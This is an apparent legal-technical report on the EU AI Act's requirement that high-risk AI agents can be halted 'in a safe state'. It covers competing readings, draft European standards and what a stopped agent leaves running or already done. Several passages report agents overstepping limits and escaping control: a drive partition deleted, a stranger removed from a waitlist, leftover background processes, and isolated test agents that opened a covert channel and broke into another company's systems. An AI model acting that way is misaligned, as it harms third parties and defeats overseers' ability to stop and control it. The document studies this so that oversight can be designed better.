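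Under the narrow reading, the words "in a safe state" add almost nothing. Parliament added them to a clause that already required a stop, and courts are reluctant to treat deliberate additions as superfluous. California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, shows how a legislature can write a narrow stop. According to Perez, the bill defined a "full shutdown" as the cessation of operation, and a separate provision required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Act instead makes the safety condition part of the description of the halt.

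Article 14(2) also supports a broader reading. It says human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, and Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. If nobody knows whether the seventh interview is in the calendar, an applicant may travel to a meeting that the recruiter knows nothing about. A stop that leaves this possibility open has not minimised the risk.

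A harm that has already happened is no longer uncertain, so it is not a risk in this sense, which counts against the broad reading. But many of the agent's past actions could still lead to harm. For example, one of the rejected applicants may accept a worse job next week because of the email. Article 14(2) therefore gives the broad reading some support. That support is limited because the article states the aim of oversight as a whole and doesn't require the stop alone to achieve it.

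In a commentary chapter on Article 14, quoted by Perez, the legal scholar Melanie Fink writes that Article 14(2) "conceptualises the human overseer as a 'fail safe'". Article 14(2) refers in particular to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. If the overseer is there for when other safeguards have failed, the stop has to work on a malfunctioning agent. It also shouldn't demand too much of the overseer. Universiteit Leiden (2026), summarising a podcast with Fink, reports her view that people are not great at double-checking algorithmic outputs, and that other safeguards should not weaken because a human is present. On that view, it would be unwise to let the safe state depend on the overseer noticing an unanswered calendar request.

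Article 15(4) gives the middle reading modest support. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, and providers may achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". Such a plan might cover a calendar service that fails to respond just as someone stops the agent. However, the Act makes these plans optional and doesn't define "fail-safe", and this provision is about errors rather than people using a stop button.

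Article 8(1) requires providers to take into account the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when meeting the requirements. So a provider need not do what nobody yet knows how to do, but it will struggle to justify leaving out a precaution that is routine elsewhere. Griesel and Matschak discuss a similar problem with the tools for interpreting a system's output. They find it hard to imagine that the legislator meant to accept outdated technology, but concede that an old method may satisfy the wording if it still works.

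Article 8(1) also requires providers to take the risk management system in Article 9 into account when they meet the other requirements. Under Article 9(5), the residual risk, meaning what remains after the provider's measures, must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall. This closely resembles the engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Together, these provisions are the closest the Act comes to defining a "safe state", which would be a halted condition whose remaining risk the provider can justify as acceptable. A system that harms nobody by stopping could then satisfy the clause by simply stopping, but the recruitment agent would have to do more.

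Article 9(3) also limits the provider's duties under Article 9 to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. No design will remove an email from a stranger's inbox, but the provider can make the agent keep a list of the people it wrote to and tell the retailer how to use the list. Under Article 9(8), the provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance. A provider that adopts the middle reading ought to decide before sale how often a stop may leave an action unaccounted for.

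The obvious worry is that the provider judges for itself what is acceptable. Another legal scholar, Lena Enqvist, observed in 2023 that the Act "vests much trust in providers". Perez quotes her on the deployer's duty to suspend use, which depends on instructions that the provider writes, but her remark applies at least as well to the safe state. Two providers could sell competing recruitment agents with quite different definitions of a safe halt.

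### Stopping and reversing

Article 14(4)(d) lists a separate ability, to "disregard, override or reverse the output" of the system. This is a good argument against the broad reading, because the drafters used the word "reverse" there and not in the point that requires a halt in a safe state.

Gardhouse and colleagues come closest to the broad reading. They discuss rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier condition, and note that a rollback needs clearly defined "safe states" to return to. They conclude that this may be impossible for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions, and they criticise Article 14(4) for naively assuming that halting or reversing an agent's actions is technically feasible. This criticism is fair for points (d) and (e) taken together. But point (e) requires the system to halt in a safe state, which need not be a state it has been in before, just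 as an aircraft that can't return to the airport it left can still land safely at another one.

Article 7(2) also suggests that the broad reading is too demanding. It lists what the Commission must consider before adding new uses to the high-risk list, including how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. Outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. It would be strange if the same law required every stop to reverse such outcomes.

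The broad reading is also hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of "halt". Perez observes that no interruption undoes what an agent has already done outside its own execution environment. To offset a rejection the agent has already sent, a person or system has to send another message, which is a compensating action. Under the broad reading, a stopped agent would therefore often have to keep acting, or hand the work to another system, before it counted as safely stopped.

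On balance, the middle reading fits the clause best. It gives "safe state" a meaning of its own without requiring the stop to remedy everything the agent did before it. The provider still can't ignore the 30 rejections, because point (d) also applies. The Act's definition of an AI system counts decisions among its outputs, so the overseer should be able to reverse the rejections as decisions, even though the emails remain in people's inboxes. At a minimum, the provider would have to supply a record of the agent's decisions and a way to change them.

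The wrongly rejected applicants should get another chance under either the broad reading or the middle reading combined with point (d), but the two differ in who decides which rejections to reverse, and when. On the broad reading, the stop isn't complete until the agent or some automatic process has withdrawn the mistaken rejections. On the middle reading, the agent stops acting, its actions are on record, and a person then decides which of them to reverse. The middle reading seems safer, because an agent just stopped for misjudging applications is a poor judge of which of its decisions to undo.

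The Act also provides separately for people affected by a system's decisions. Perez notes that someone contesting a loan or a grade wants the decision revisited rather than the model halted. Article 86 allows such a person to obtain an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions, and Article 85 allows them to complain to a market surveillance authority. Neither article guarantees a reversal, but reading the stop clause broadly would be an odd way to fill that gap, since it would help only the people affected by a run that somebody happened to stop.

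### When the stop itself does harm

Griesel and Matschak, citing Ulrich Gassner's work on medical devices, give the example of an AI system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation and could cause the patient's death if switched off. They read "safe state" as a limit on the stop button and welcome that limit in such cases. They find it "not understandable" that the negotiators dropped Parliament's exception for interference that increases the risks.

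Their reading of "safe state" resolves most of their complaint about the exception. If the system only has to halt safely, the monitor can sound an alarm and keep measuring until a nurse has connected another one. The exception would matter only where no safe halt exists because neither a person nor another machine can take over in time. The provider of such a system would have to argue that a stop is not "appropriate and proportionate", or accept that it can't sell the system. Machinery law supports that argument only a little, because its exception for emergency stops still requires a normal stop.

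Part of the exception also remains in Article 8(1). Parliament had tied the exception to the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the article applies the same standard to all the high-risk requirements.

Office agents can also do harm by stopping. Suppose a public authority uses an agent to move families from an old benefit to a new one. For each family, the agent cancels the old payment and then creates the new one. If the overseer stops the agent between the two steps, the family receives nothing that month. On the narrow reading, the agent is in a safe state because it has taken no further actions, even though stopping it left the family without money.

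That result is hard to defend. Under the machinery rules, an emergency stop must not create additional risks. This requirement doesn't bind software providers, but Parliament borrowed "safe state" from the same engineering tradition, and a court could reasonably look to that tradition for the term's meaning. The middle reading would require the agent to create the new payment, restore the old one, or make sure someone finds out that no payment is in place before the rent is due.

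Restoring the old payment is a kind of reversal, so the middle and broad readings overlap slightly. A workable way to separate them is to ask what caused the harm. If the stop left a step half done, dealing with that step is part of stopping safely. Correcting a wrong decision that the agent carried out an hour before the stop belongs under point (d).

### When nobody is in physical danger

Most Annex III uses threaten people's rights more than their physical safety, and it is somewhat unclear whether "safe state" covers rights. Article 14(2) lists "health, safety or fundamental rights" as separate items, and "safe" matches only "safety". If the term covered only physical safety, an agent that screens job applications would be in a safe state however it stopped.

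The legislator can't have wanted that for systems that are on the high-risk list largely because of their effect on rights. Article 14(4) gives overseers their abilities in order to implement the earlier paragraphs, which include the aim of minimising risks to fundamental rights. The Act also counts a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, as it does a death. Still, no court or authority has confirmed that an unfair halt is unsafe.

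If "safe state" does cover rights, the experience of machine builders offers little guidance. Suppose a city's agent is recalculating housing benefit for 1,000 households in alphabetical order, and the overseer stops it after 400 because it is underpaying single parents. Nobody is in physical danger, but 400 households are now on the new figures and 600 on the old ones, so two families in identical circumstances may receive different amounts because of their surnames. The stop created this split, which will last until someone deals with it.

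Letting the agent finish would treat everyone alike, but only by extending the error to the remaining single parents. A better design would hold back all the results until the batch is complete and a person has approved it. A stop after 400 households would then change nobody's benefit. If the agent has to act case by case, the stop could mark the 400 results as provisional, and the city could keep paying the old amounts while it checks them. Either approach would satisfy the middle reading. Point (d) would cover repaying single parents who have already received too little.

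The warehouse job raises a similar problem. If the recruiter keeps the interviews that the agent booked properly, the retailer may fill the job before anyone reads the other 120 applications. This may or may not be unlawful. The right to equality before the law in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds public bodies when they implement EU law, so it is more relevant to the city than to the retailer. EU employment law prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin and age, but not on the basis of an applicant's place in a queue.

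The order of the queue can still correlate with one of those grounds. An agent that sorts applications by surname or graduation year may leave a disproportionate number from one ethnic or age group unread when it stops. The provider could reduce that risk by having the agent read applications in random order, and could largely remove it by holding back all invitations until the agent has read every application.

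## What do the draft European standards add?

The Act states its requirements, including the one about a "safe state", in general terms, and European technical standards are supposed to explain how providers can meet them in practice. A draft standard on human oversight has a clause headed "Safe state transition".

### How a standard gains legal effect

The European Commission first sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and electrical engineering. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, then writes the standards. People from more than 20 countries take part, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for national officials. They represent large and small businesses, researchers, consumers and NGOs, and have to agree on the content. The Commission's AI Office also joins the working groups and comments on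 whether the drafts meet the request.

Once a draft is mature, national standards bodies publish it for a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment. The members of CEN and CENELEC then normally hold a formal vote on the final text. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the members skip this vote for the AI standards if the enquiry has a positive outcome, and JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version of the standard.

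With the shortcut, the first version of the standard could be published with a known problem in its safe-state clause. For example, someone might point out during the enquiry that the clause works for a factory robot but makes no sense for an agent acting in other companies' systems, and the national bodies might approve the draft anyway. CEN-CENELEC also asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the fast track could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC calls the measures exceptional and temporary.

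A standard gains legal effect under the Act only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Article 40 then gives systems that follow the standard a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. Consultants check drafts against a common list of criteria, according to CEN-CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)*. After the standard is published, the Commission must verify that it "satisfies the requirements which it aims to cover", in the words of EU law quoted by the European Ombudsman, before citing it.

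If the recruitment agent halts as the standard prescribes, the presumption requires an authority that considers the halt unsafe to show why following the standard was not enough. The provider can also prove compliance without following the standard. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law and that the Court can interpret it.

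### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), replaced one from 2023 and covers ten areas, including human oversight. For human oversight, the Commission asks only for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 14". The stop clause is one of those elements, so a standard that left it out would be incomplete, but the Commission did not indicate what a safe state might be.

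The request gave much more detail on accuracy. It defined the term and asked that providers select, declare and measure suitable metrics for it. The general part of the request also referred to specific human oversight requirements for particular sectors, but the section it cited contained none.

The request's general rules do limit what JTC 21 can write about safe states. A standard may define a term that the Act leaves undefined, provided the definition doesn't contradict the legislature's intent or objectives. So JTC 21 may define "safe state", but if it adopted the narrow reading, the Commission could object that Parliament meant the words to add something.

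JTC 21 also can't rely on a reference to IEC 61508, the engineering standard that defines a safe state for equipment. Under the standardisation request, JTC 21 may not claim that a clause covers the legal requirement if the clause only refers to another standard. Where applicable, the standards must also include objectively verifiable criteria and test methods. For the stop clause, one criterion might be how often an agent halts without a record of what happened to its last request.

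Providers also benefit from the requirement that the standards reflect the state of the art. The request describes this as accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include experimental research. A technique for undoing an agent's actions that exists only in research papers would therefore probably not become part of the standard.

Finally, each standard needs an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and identifies any requirements the standard doesn't cover. If the annex listed only part of Article 14(4)(e) as covered, a provider that followed the standard would have to show separately that its stop function meets the rest of that provision.

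### If no standard is ready in time

The timetable for the standards has slipped more than once. The first deadline was April 2025. The 2025 request sets a new deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the Commission adopted the request, while the presentation from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's target is the last quarter of 2026.

CEN-CENELEC adopted one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). That was less than nine months after CEN-CENELEC announced that its enquiry would start within weeks. The human oversight draft reached its enquiry at the end of July 2026, so at the same pace it would be ready around April 2027.

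It could also take longer. The companion draft on logging went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, and the catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. If the oversight standard also took a year, it would appear around the end of July 2027, leaving the Commission about four months to review and cite it before Article 14 starts to apply to recruitment agents on 2 December 2027. These are rough projections from two other documents, but under either one the standard would arrive after the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. The Commission may therefore have to extend the request again.

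Without a cited standard, the provider of the recruitment agent could still assess its own product, but the technical documentation would have to describe in detail how the product meets the stop clause, instead of listing a standard the provider followed. The assessment procedure changes only for biometric systems, whose providers must use an outside assessment body under Article 43(1) if they have no harmonised standards or equivalent specifications to apply.

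Under Article 41 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards are late or inadequate. Following them gives the same presumption of conformity as following the standards. They are harder to depart from than a standard, because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

### How human oversight got its own draft

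JTC 21 originally planned to cover human oversight in a broad framework for trustworthy AI. According to DIN, the German standards body, work on the framework began in April 2024. An early catalogue entry from ISS, the Serbian standards body, says the first part, prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), covers logging, transparency and human oversight. On 18 February 2026, the German engineering association VDE still expected that part to cover oversight, according to its *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026).

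By March 2026, JTC 21 was splitting the draft. On 11 March, ISS registered a new part, prEN 18229-3, which still combined transparency with human oversight. A July data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a separate part for each of the three subjects.

The split has left an error in another draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), known as prEN 18228, still refers to Part 1 by its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight". It lists Part 1 as a source of requirements, so a provider who looks there for the oversight rules will find a standard on logging. JTC 21 can easily correct this before publication.

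BSI, the UK standards body and still a member of CEN after Brexit, published the human oversight draft for comment on 30 July 2026 (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Its comment page for the draft shows four comments. In Germany, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) appeared on 7 August, and the enquiry ran until 7 October 2026. The text can still change, and building an agent to the draft now gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

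### What the human oversight draft covers

DIN sells the draft standard prEN 18229-3 from €105.20 and publishes only its table of contents for free. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not what a provider has to do about them. The final version may be easier to obtain, because the Court of Justice held in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

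The main part, clause 5 (pages 13–26), starts with risk management, including the identification of risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe" (5.2.2). How quickly a person can react to an agent has to be measured, but a standard could at least make providers consider it before they rely on a stop button.

Providers of fast agents will probably turn first to clause 5.2.4, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The stop clause has no exception for technical infeasibility. The heading of 5.2.4 would fit a clause that lets providers do without real-time intervention altogether, or one that requires another safeguard instead, such as a delay before the agent's actions take effect. The second approach would raise less difficulty, while the first would require the Commission to decide whether it was compatible with Article 14(4)(e).

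Clause 5.3 divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the recruitment example, a retailer might review last week's rejections, have the software alert someone when the rejection rate jumps, or have a recruiter watch the agent as it works. Reviewing last week's rejections can lead to a mistake being corrected, but it comes too late to stop the run that caused it. It would be useful to know whether the draft lets a provider rely on retrospective review alone, and for what kinds of system.

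Clause 5.4 covers oversight measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. It includes conditions for such measures and "limitations on residual risk". The maker of the recruitment agent might want to build a simple off switch and tell the retailer to deal with any half-finished bookings. If the limitations are strict, they could prevent the maker from leaving so much of the safe halt to the retailer.

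The Act's stop clause corresponds to clause 5.7, which covers intervention functions for "designated persons", apparently the draft's name for overseers. Clause 5.7 has separate subclauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing the system's output (5.7.2 to 5.7.4) and on "safe state transition" (5.7.5). This follows the Act's division between reversing and halting. However, the headings leave open whether 5.7.5 requires the agent to undo a half-finished step on its way to a safe state.

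The safe-state subclause takes up a page at most. It begins on page 23, after two others, and the next clause begins on page 24. By comparison, the special rules for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, run from page 24 to page 26. A single page has room for a definition and some general requirements, but it can hardly describe a safe halt for recruitment, exam marking and border control separately. Providers will probably still have to work out much of what a safe halt means for each use.

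If the draft defines "safe state", the definition may be in clause 3.4 (pages 11 to about 13), which covers terms related to human oversight. The table of contents doesn't list the individual terms.

### Risk and logging in the companion drafts

Free samples of the risk management and logging drafts contain some of their actual text, which bears on the stop clause in several ways.

The risk management draft requires a provider to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". So if a safe state is a halted condition whose remaining risk is acceptable, the draft gives the provider a method for deciding what is acceptable but leaves the decision to the provider. An authority could at least check each halt against the provider's criteria.

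The draft also has an annex on setting these criteria for interference with fundamental rights. JTC 21 finished an earlier version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026).

The drafts are more helpful on whether a halt can be unsafe when nobody is in physical danger. The logging draft takes its definition of harm from the risk management draft, which includes "interference with fundamental rights" as well as damage to health. The interference may be economic or psychological, and the person affected need not know about it. According to a note in the CEN text, "safety" in the document means protection from harm caused by using the AI system, so it includes protection from interference with people's rights.

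The human oversight draft may well use the same definitions, because the Commission's request requires all the standards to use common terms. If it does, a halt that unlawfully disadvantaged some applicants could be unsafe even if they never found out. This would be a decent argument against a provider that wanted to limit "safe state" to physical safety. But the argument would rest on technical definitions, and the Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

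The same definition leaves out purely commercial losses. Damage to property counts as harm only when it can lead to injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. If stopping a recruitment agent leaves the retailer paying twice for the same job advertisement, the retailer has reason to complain to the provider, but the loss is not harm under this definition.

The logging draft could also help an overseer find out what an agent was doing when it stopped. It defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, which, according to a note, includes an expected change that does not occur. If the agent asks a calendar service to book an interview and no confirmation arrives, the missing confirmation can be an event. The definition alone doesn't require the agent to record it, since providers choose which events to log under the draft's other rules. But a provider that wants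 to account for actions still unfinished when the agent stops would have good reason to log such events.

Where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must also arrange for logs to be kept long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. An applicant may not learn for months that they lost a job because of a mistaken rejection, and logs deleted after a week would be gone by then.

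### What other guidance adds about stopping

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own non-binding guideline on human oversight (AESIA, 2025). It developed the guideline through a pilot "regulatory sandbox", in which companies and authorities work together on compliance. AESIA plans to update the guideline in light of the omnibus.

AESIA understands Article 14(4)(e) as requiring a mechanism for deactivating the system "and/or an associated procedure". It later recommends a mechanism for "immediate deactivation" and a business continuity plan so that the process the system supports can recover. It quotes the Act's phrase "safe state" but doesn't define it or explain how to reach such a state.

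Immediate deactivation is suitable for an agent that only ranks CVs, but less so for the agent that moves families to a new benefit. If that agent stopped halfway through a case, the family would depend on the continuity plan to get any money. The plan could require staff to look for unfinished cases straight away, but the office could equally follow it and resume work without anyone noticing the missing payment. A provider following AESIA's advice would be wise to let the agent finish or undo its current step before deactivating it.

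The guideline's advice on autonomy may do more to make stopping safe. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect. It is wary of systems that act first and leave people to reverse the results, because effects on fundamental rights can be hard to undo. If a recruiter has to approve every rejection, fewer mistaken rejections will have been sent by the time someone stops the agent.

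The drawback is that the recruiter may have to make 200 decisions that the agent was supposed to take over. AESIA acknowledges that a human often cannot intervene in every action when there are many. Its two worked examples, a smart insulin pump and a system for granting social aid, avoid this problem by having a professional approve what the system proposes. Neither example covers someone stopping a system that is already acting on its own decisions, which is the situation an agent's overseer is likely to face.

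The international document ISO/IEC 42105 will also provide guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems, according to the scope in ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2024). A later draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. The draft extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, whose scope includes moving a system from one state to another and transferring control. IEEE 7009, from a US-based engineering association, covers the fail-safe design of autonomous systems.

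A provider can use methods from these documents and describe them in its technical documentation, but following them gives no presumption of conformity with Article 14. JTC 21 could include parts of the ISO and IEC work in a European standard. Under the Commission's request, it would first have to ensure that the material is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including the protection of fundamental rights.

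## What is left running or already done when an agent is stopped mid-task?

The draft standards leave most of the definition of a safe halt to the provider. To write it, the provider needs to know what its agent may leave behind when someone stops it, both in the agent itself and in other companies' systems. This depends on how far each of the agent's actions had progressed.

### Inside a single step

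Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, describe an agent's run as a stream of events in which the agent reasons, acts and observes the result, and the user can break in at any time. When the recruitment agent rejects an applicant, the stream looks roughly like this:

1. The model writes a request to change the applicant's status to "rejected".
2. The agent's program turns that text into a tool call and sends it to the employer's database.
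3. The database changes the status.
4. The database returns a confirmation, and the program adds it to the text that the model works from.
5. The model writes its next request, to send the applicant a rejection email.

If someone stops the agent while the model is writing its first request, only unfinished text remains. The outcome is much the same if the model has finished but the program hasn't sent the tool call, unless the program saves unsent calls and sends them after a restart.

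After sending the call, the agent can't tell whether the call was lost, the database hasn't processed it yet, or the database has already changed the status until it receives confirmation. If the stop kills the program before then, the program won't be running to receive any confirmation the database sends.

If the agent is stopped just after the confirmation, its own records are accurate, but the database lists the applicant as rejected and nobody has told them.

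Zhai and colleagues separate the agent's memory, which is only data and can always be restored to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which can be restored only in part. Restoring the agent's memory to a moment before the rejection therefore doesn't restore the applicant's status. It may make things worse, because the agent no longer has a record of what it did and may do it again.

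Agents often have several tool calls open at once, so when an agent is stopped, some actions may not have started, others may still be running and others may have finished long before.

### Five conditions an action can be in

At the moment of a stop, each action is in one of five conditions:

- Not yet issued. The stop prevents it.
- In flight. The result is still unknown.
- Completed and reversible. Someone can restore exactly what was there before, for example by deleting a file that the agent created.
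- Completed and only compensable. A compensating action is the best remedy available. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a booked ticket that someone cancels for a fee.
- Completed and irreversible. Nothing offsets it at an acceptable cost. Their examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data that has no backup.

Making an agent more capable doesn't change which condition an action is in. Zhai and colleagues point out, for example, that a better planner cannot unsend an email.

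Fewer actions can be reversed than one might expect. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring the earlier state exactly. There must be a full record of that state, whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change.

Real incidents show how these requirements can fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 documented incidents with AI agents, counting chatbots as agents. In one case, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a whole drive partition while clearing a single project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, which left little to restore from. In another, an agent testing what it could do in a booking system removed a stranger from a waitlist. When its user asked it to undo this, it reported that it couldn't give the person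 their place back.

Waghmare and Sufi also found that restoring a system to its exact earlier state can cause damage. In one of their database experiments, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state, but it also erased the other person's row.

Researchers classify sent emails differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of a message to outsiders in their most severe class, even if someone can delete the stored copy. The classification depends on which effect one wants to undo. A correction can withdraw the decision in a rejection email and, if it arrives quickly, may repair most of the harm. But if the agent has sent one applicant's medical details to another, a correction achieves almost nothing, because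 the harm comes from someone having read the message.

An action's condition can also change after the agent has stopped. *POLAR* (2026), a system that blocks tool calls it rates as too hard to undo, allows for this in its scoring. An exact undo scores w, a weight attached to that particular undo. A compensating action scores

w × (1 − l)

where l is the weight given to whatever the compensation fails to restore. With w = 1 and l = 0.3, for example, the score is 0.7. Some undos keep their score only while a condition holds, and drop to zero when it doesn't. A hotel booking with free cancellation until 6 p.m. would work like this. If the overseer stops the agent at 5:50, the booking is easy to reverse, but twenty minutes later it isn't, although the agent has done nothing in between.

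It is hard to say how many of an agent's tools have irreversible effects. With AI assistance, Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools available through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to other software. They judged that 333 of the tools change nothing, and put 115 of the other 203 (57%) in the most severe class. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 ratings, also with AI assistance, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more severe than the draft. If ratings from one research team differ this often, two providers could easily classify the same action differently.

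### What outlives the agent's program

Ending an agent's program doesn't necessarily end what the agent started. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a framework in which a separate background program keeps agents running, so the main agent and its sub-agents (the helpers it has started) keep working if the user disconnects. Messages to an inactive agent wait in a queue until it becomes active again. This design is useful for long tasks, but an overseer can't stop the agents just by closing the window.

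Agents also start ordinary programs and don't always shut them down. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, Claude and Gemini leave background processes running, while Codex removes them. The paper also notes that long-running background tasks and scheduled jobs have no single register or shutdown mechanism. Suppose the recruitment agent has scheduled a reminder for nine o'clock tomorrow morning, telling applicants to complete a test. If the scheduler is a separate service, it will send the reminder even if the agent is stopped tonight.

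A lock is a marker that stops two people or programs from changing the same record at once. Many databases release their locks when a program disconnects, but some business software marks a record as "being edited" until it is closed. If the agent is stopped before it closes such a record, the recruiter may be unable to correct the agent's mistakes in it.

An agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems, usually remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them. A sub-agent that is still running can keep using them. Revoking them immediately can prevent this, but it may also cut off the access that the overseer needs to cancel a pending email or withdraw a booking.

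Pending work can do harm before anyone knows it exists. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which an attacker tricked a trading agent into moving funds, and nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. Physical work that an agent has set in motion can also continue after the agent is stopped. A bot at an Australian telecommunications firm wrongly sent out field technicians and kept doing so while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it did not recall the technicians already on their way.

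### Six places to stop an agent

Perez identifies six sites where someone can halt a running agentic system. Different organisations usually control them, and a halt at any one of them is incomplete.

| Site | Who typically controls it | Why a halt there is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | The program may still carry out instructions that the model has already issued |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route |
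| The server that runs the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | Someone or something can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
| The computing hardware under the model | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who can acquire chips, not how they operate |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The power cut may corrupt logs and leaves outside effects untouched |

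The recruitment agent's provider, which has the duty under Article 14, isn't in the middle column. It controls one of these sites only if it also has another role, such as hosting the agent's program for its customers. Many software companies do this, so they control the program's server and often its connections to tools.

Perez doesn't treat the list as exhaustive. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not modify, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez counts the agents' communication channel as another place where someone could have interrupted them.

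A halt at any of these sites removes something the agent needs to act again, such as its model, tools or electricity. An interview already in a calendar doesn't depend on any of these, so it stays there. Perez calls such effects, including those in the deployer's own systems, the "blind spot of stop".

Whether a stopped agent is in a safe state depends partly on where the halt took place and what it left behind. If only the model stops, the program can still receive confirmations for actions already under way, which gives the overseer a better chance of learning what happened. But the program may also carry out instructions that were waiting. Cutting the power prevents that but risks losing the record of everything the agent did before the halt.

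### The recruitment agent after 27 seconds

Suppose the recruitment agent starts judging applicants by the wrong criteria and rejecting people who should have gone through. It takes 27 seconds for someone to notice and for the stop to take effect. In that time the agent completes 108 actions, or four per second. It changes 60 applicants' statuses in the employer's database, submits 40 rejection emails, and creates 8 invitations to an online test at an outside vendor. When the agent stops, the mail service has delivered 30 of the emails and still has 10 in its queue.

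The figures are invented, but the setting is ordinary. Nannini and colleagues list applicant tracking systems such as Workday and Greenhouse among the software that recruitment agents use.

The 60 status changes are probably reversible, but only if the database kept the old statuses and the overseer has permission to restore them. It also matters whether anyone has acted on the changes. Some applicant tracking systems can send a message automatically when a status changes, and some let applicants check their status online. Restoring the statuses late carries the risk that Waghmare and Sufi found in their experiments. If an applicant withdraws that afternoon and the recruiter records it, restoring all 60 old statuses in the evening would make the withdrawn application active again.

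The 30 delivered emails cannot be unsent, but the employer can compensate for the decisions in them by writing to the applicants again and reconsidering their applications. This works better the sooner the employer writes, because applicants may accept other jobs in the meantime.

The 10 queued emails are the hardest to classify. The mail service accepted them and returned a confirmation, so the agent's log shows 40 emails sent. Strictly speaking, these 10 are no longer in flight, because the agent has received a result for each of them. But the rejections haven't reached the applicants yet, and a provider that classified actions only by its own log would miss the one group of emails that someone can still stop. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences and not only by the command, and the same approach makes sense here. The emails should count as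 in flight until they reach the applicants or the mail service discards them.

The status of the 8 test invitations can change while the overseer is still reading the log. If the vendor hasn't notified the applicants, the employer can probably withdraw the invitations without a trace. Once the vendor has notified them, the employer can only cancel and apologise, and it may still have to pay the vendor. The vendor will also have the applicants' names and email addresses, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that cancelling a tool call does not remove copied data.

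On the narrow reading, none of this matters. The agent is in a safe state because there is no 109th action, even if the ten queued emails go out a minute later, since it is the mail service that sends them. The other two readings demand more:

| What the agent did | Middle reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| 60 status changes | List them, and flag any that the stop left half done | Restore the correct statuses |
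| 30 emails delivered | Record who received one | Send corrections and reopen the applications |
| 10 emails queued | Cancel them, or establish which ones went out | Cancel them, and correct any that went out |
| 8 test invitations | Establish whether the applicants have received them | Withdraw the mistaken ones and inform anyone who has seen theirs |

Comparing the groups also reveals a problem that the agent's log would not show as an error. If the 40 emails correspond to 40 of the 60 status changes, the other 20 applicants are marked as rejected but have no email on the way. Had the agent kept running, they would have received a wrong rejection that they could at least have challenged. Because of the stop, they have been rejected without being told, so the middle reading requires someone to deal with their cases.

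Even under the broad reading, a provider cannot restore the situation as it was before the 27 seconds began, because thirty people have read, or may have read, that they didn't get the job. The provider could satisfy that reading only if compensation counts where reversal is impossible, and someone would have to decide what compensation is good enough.

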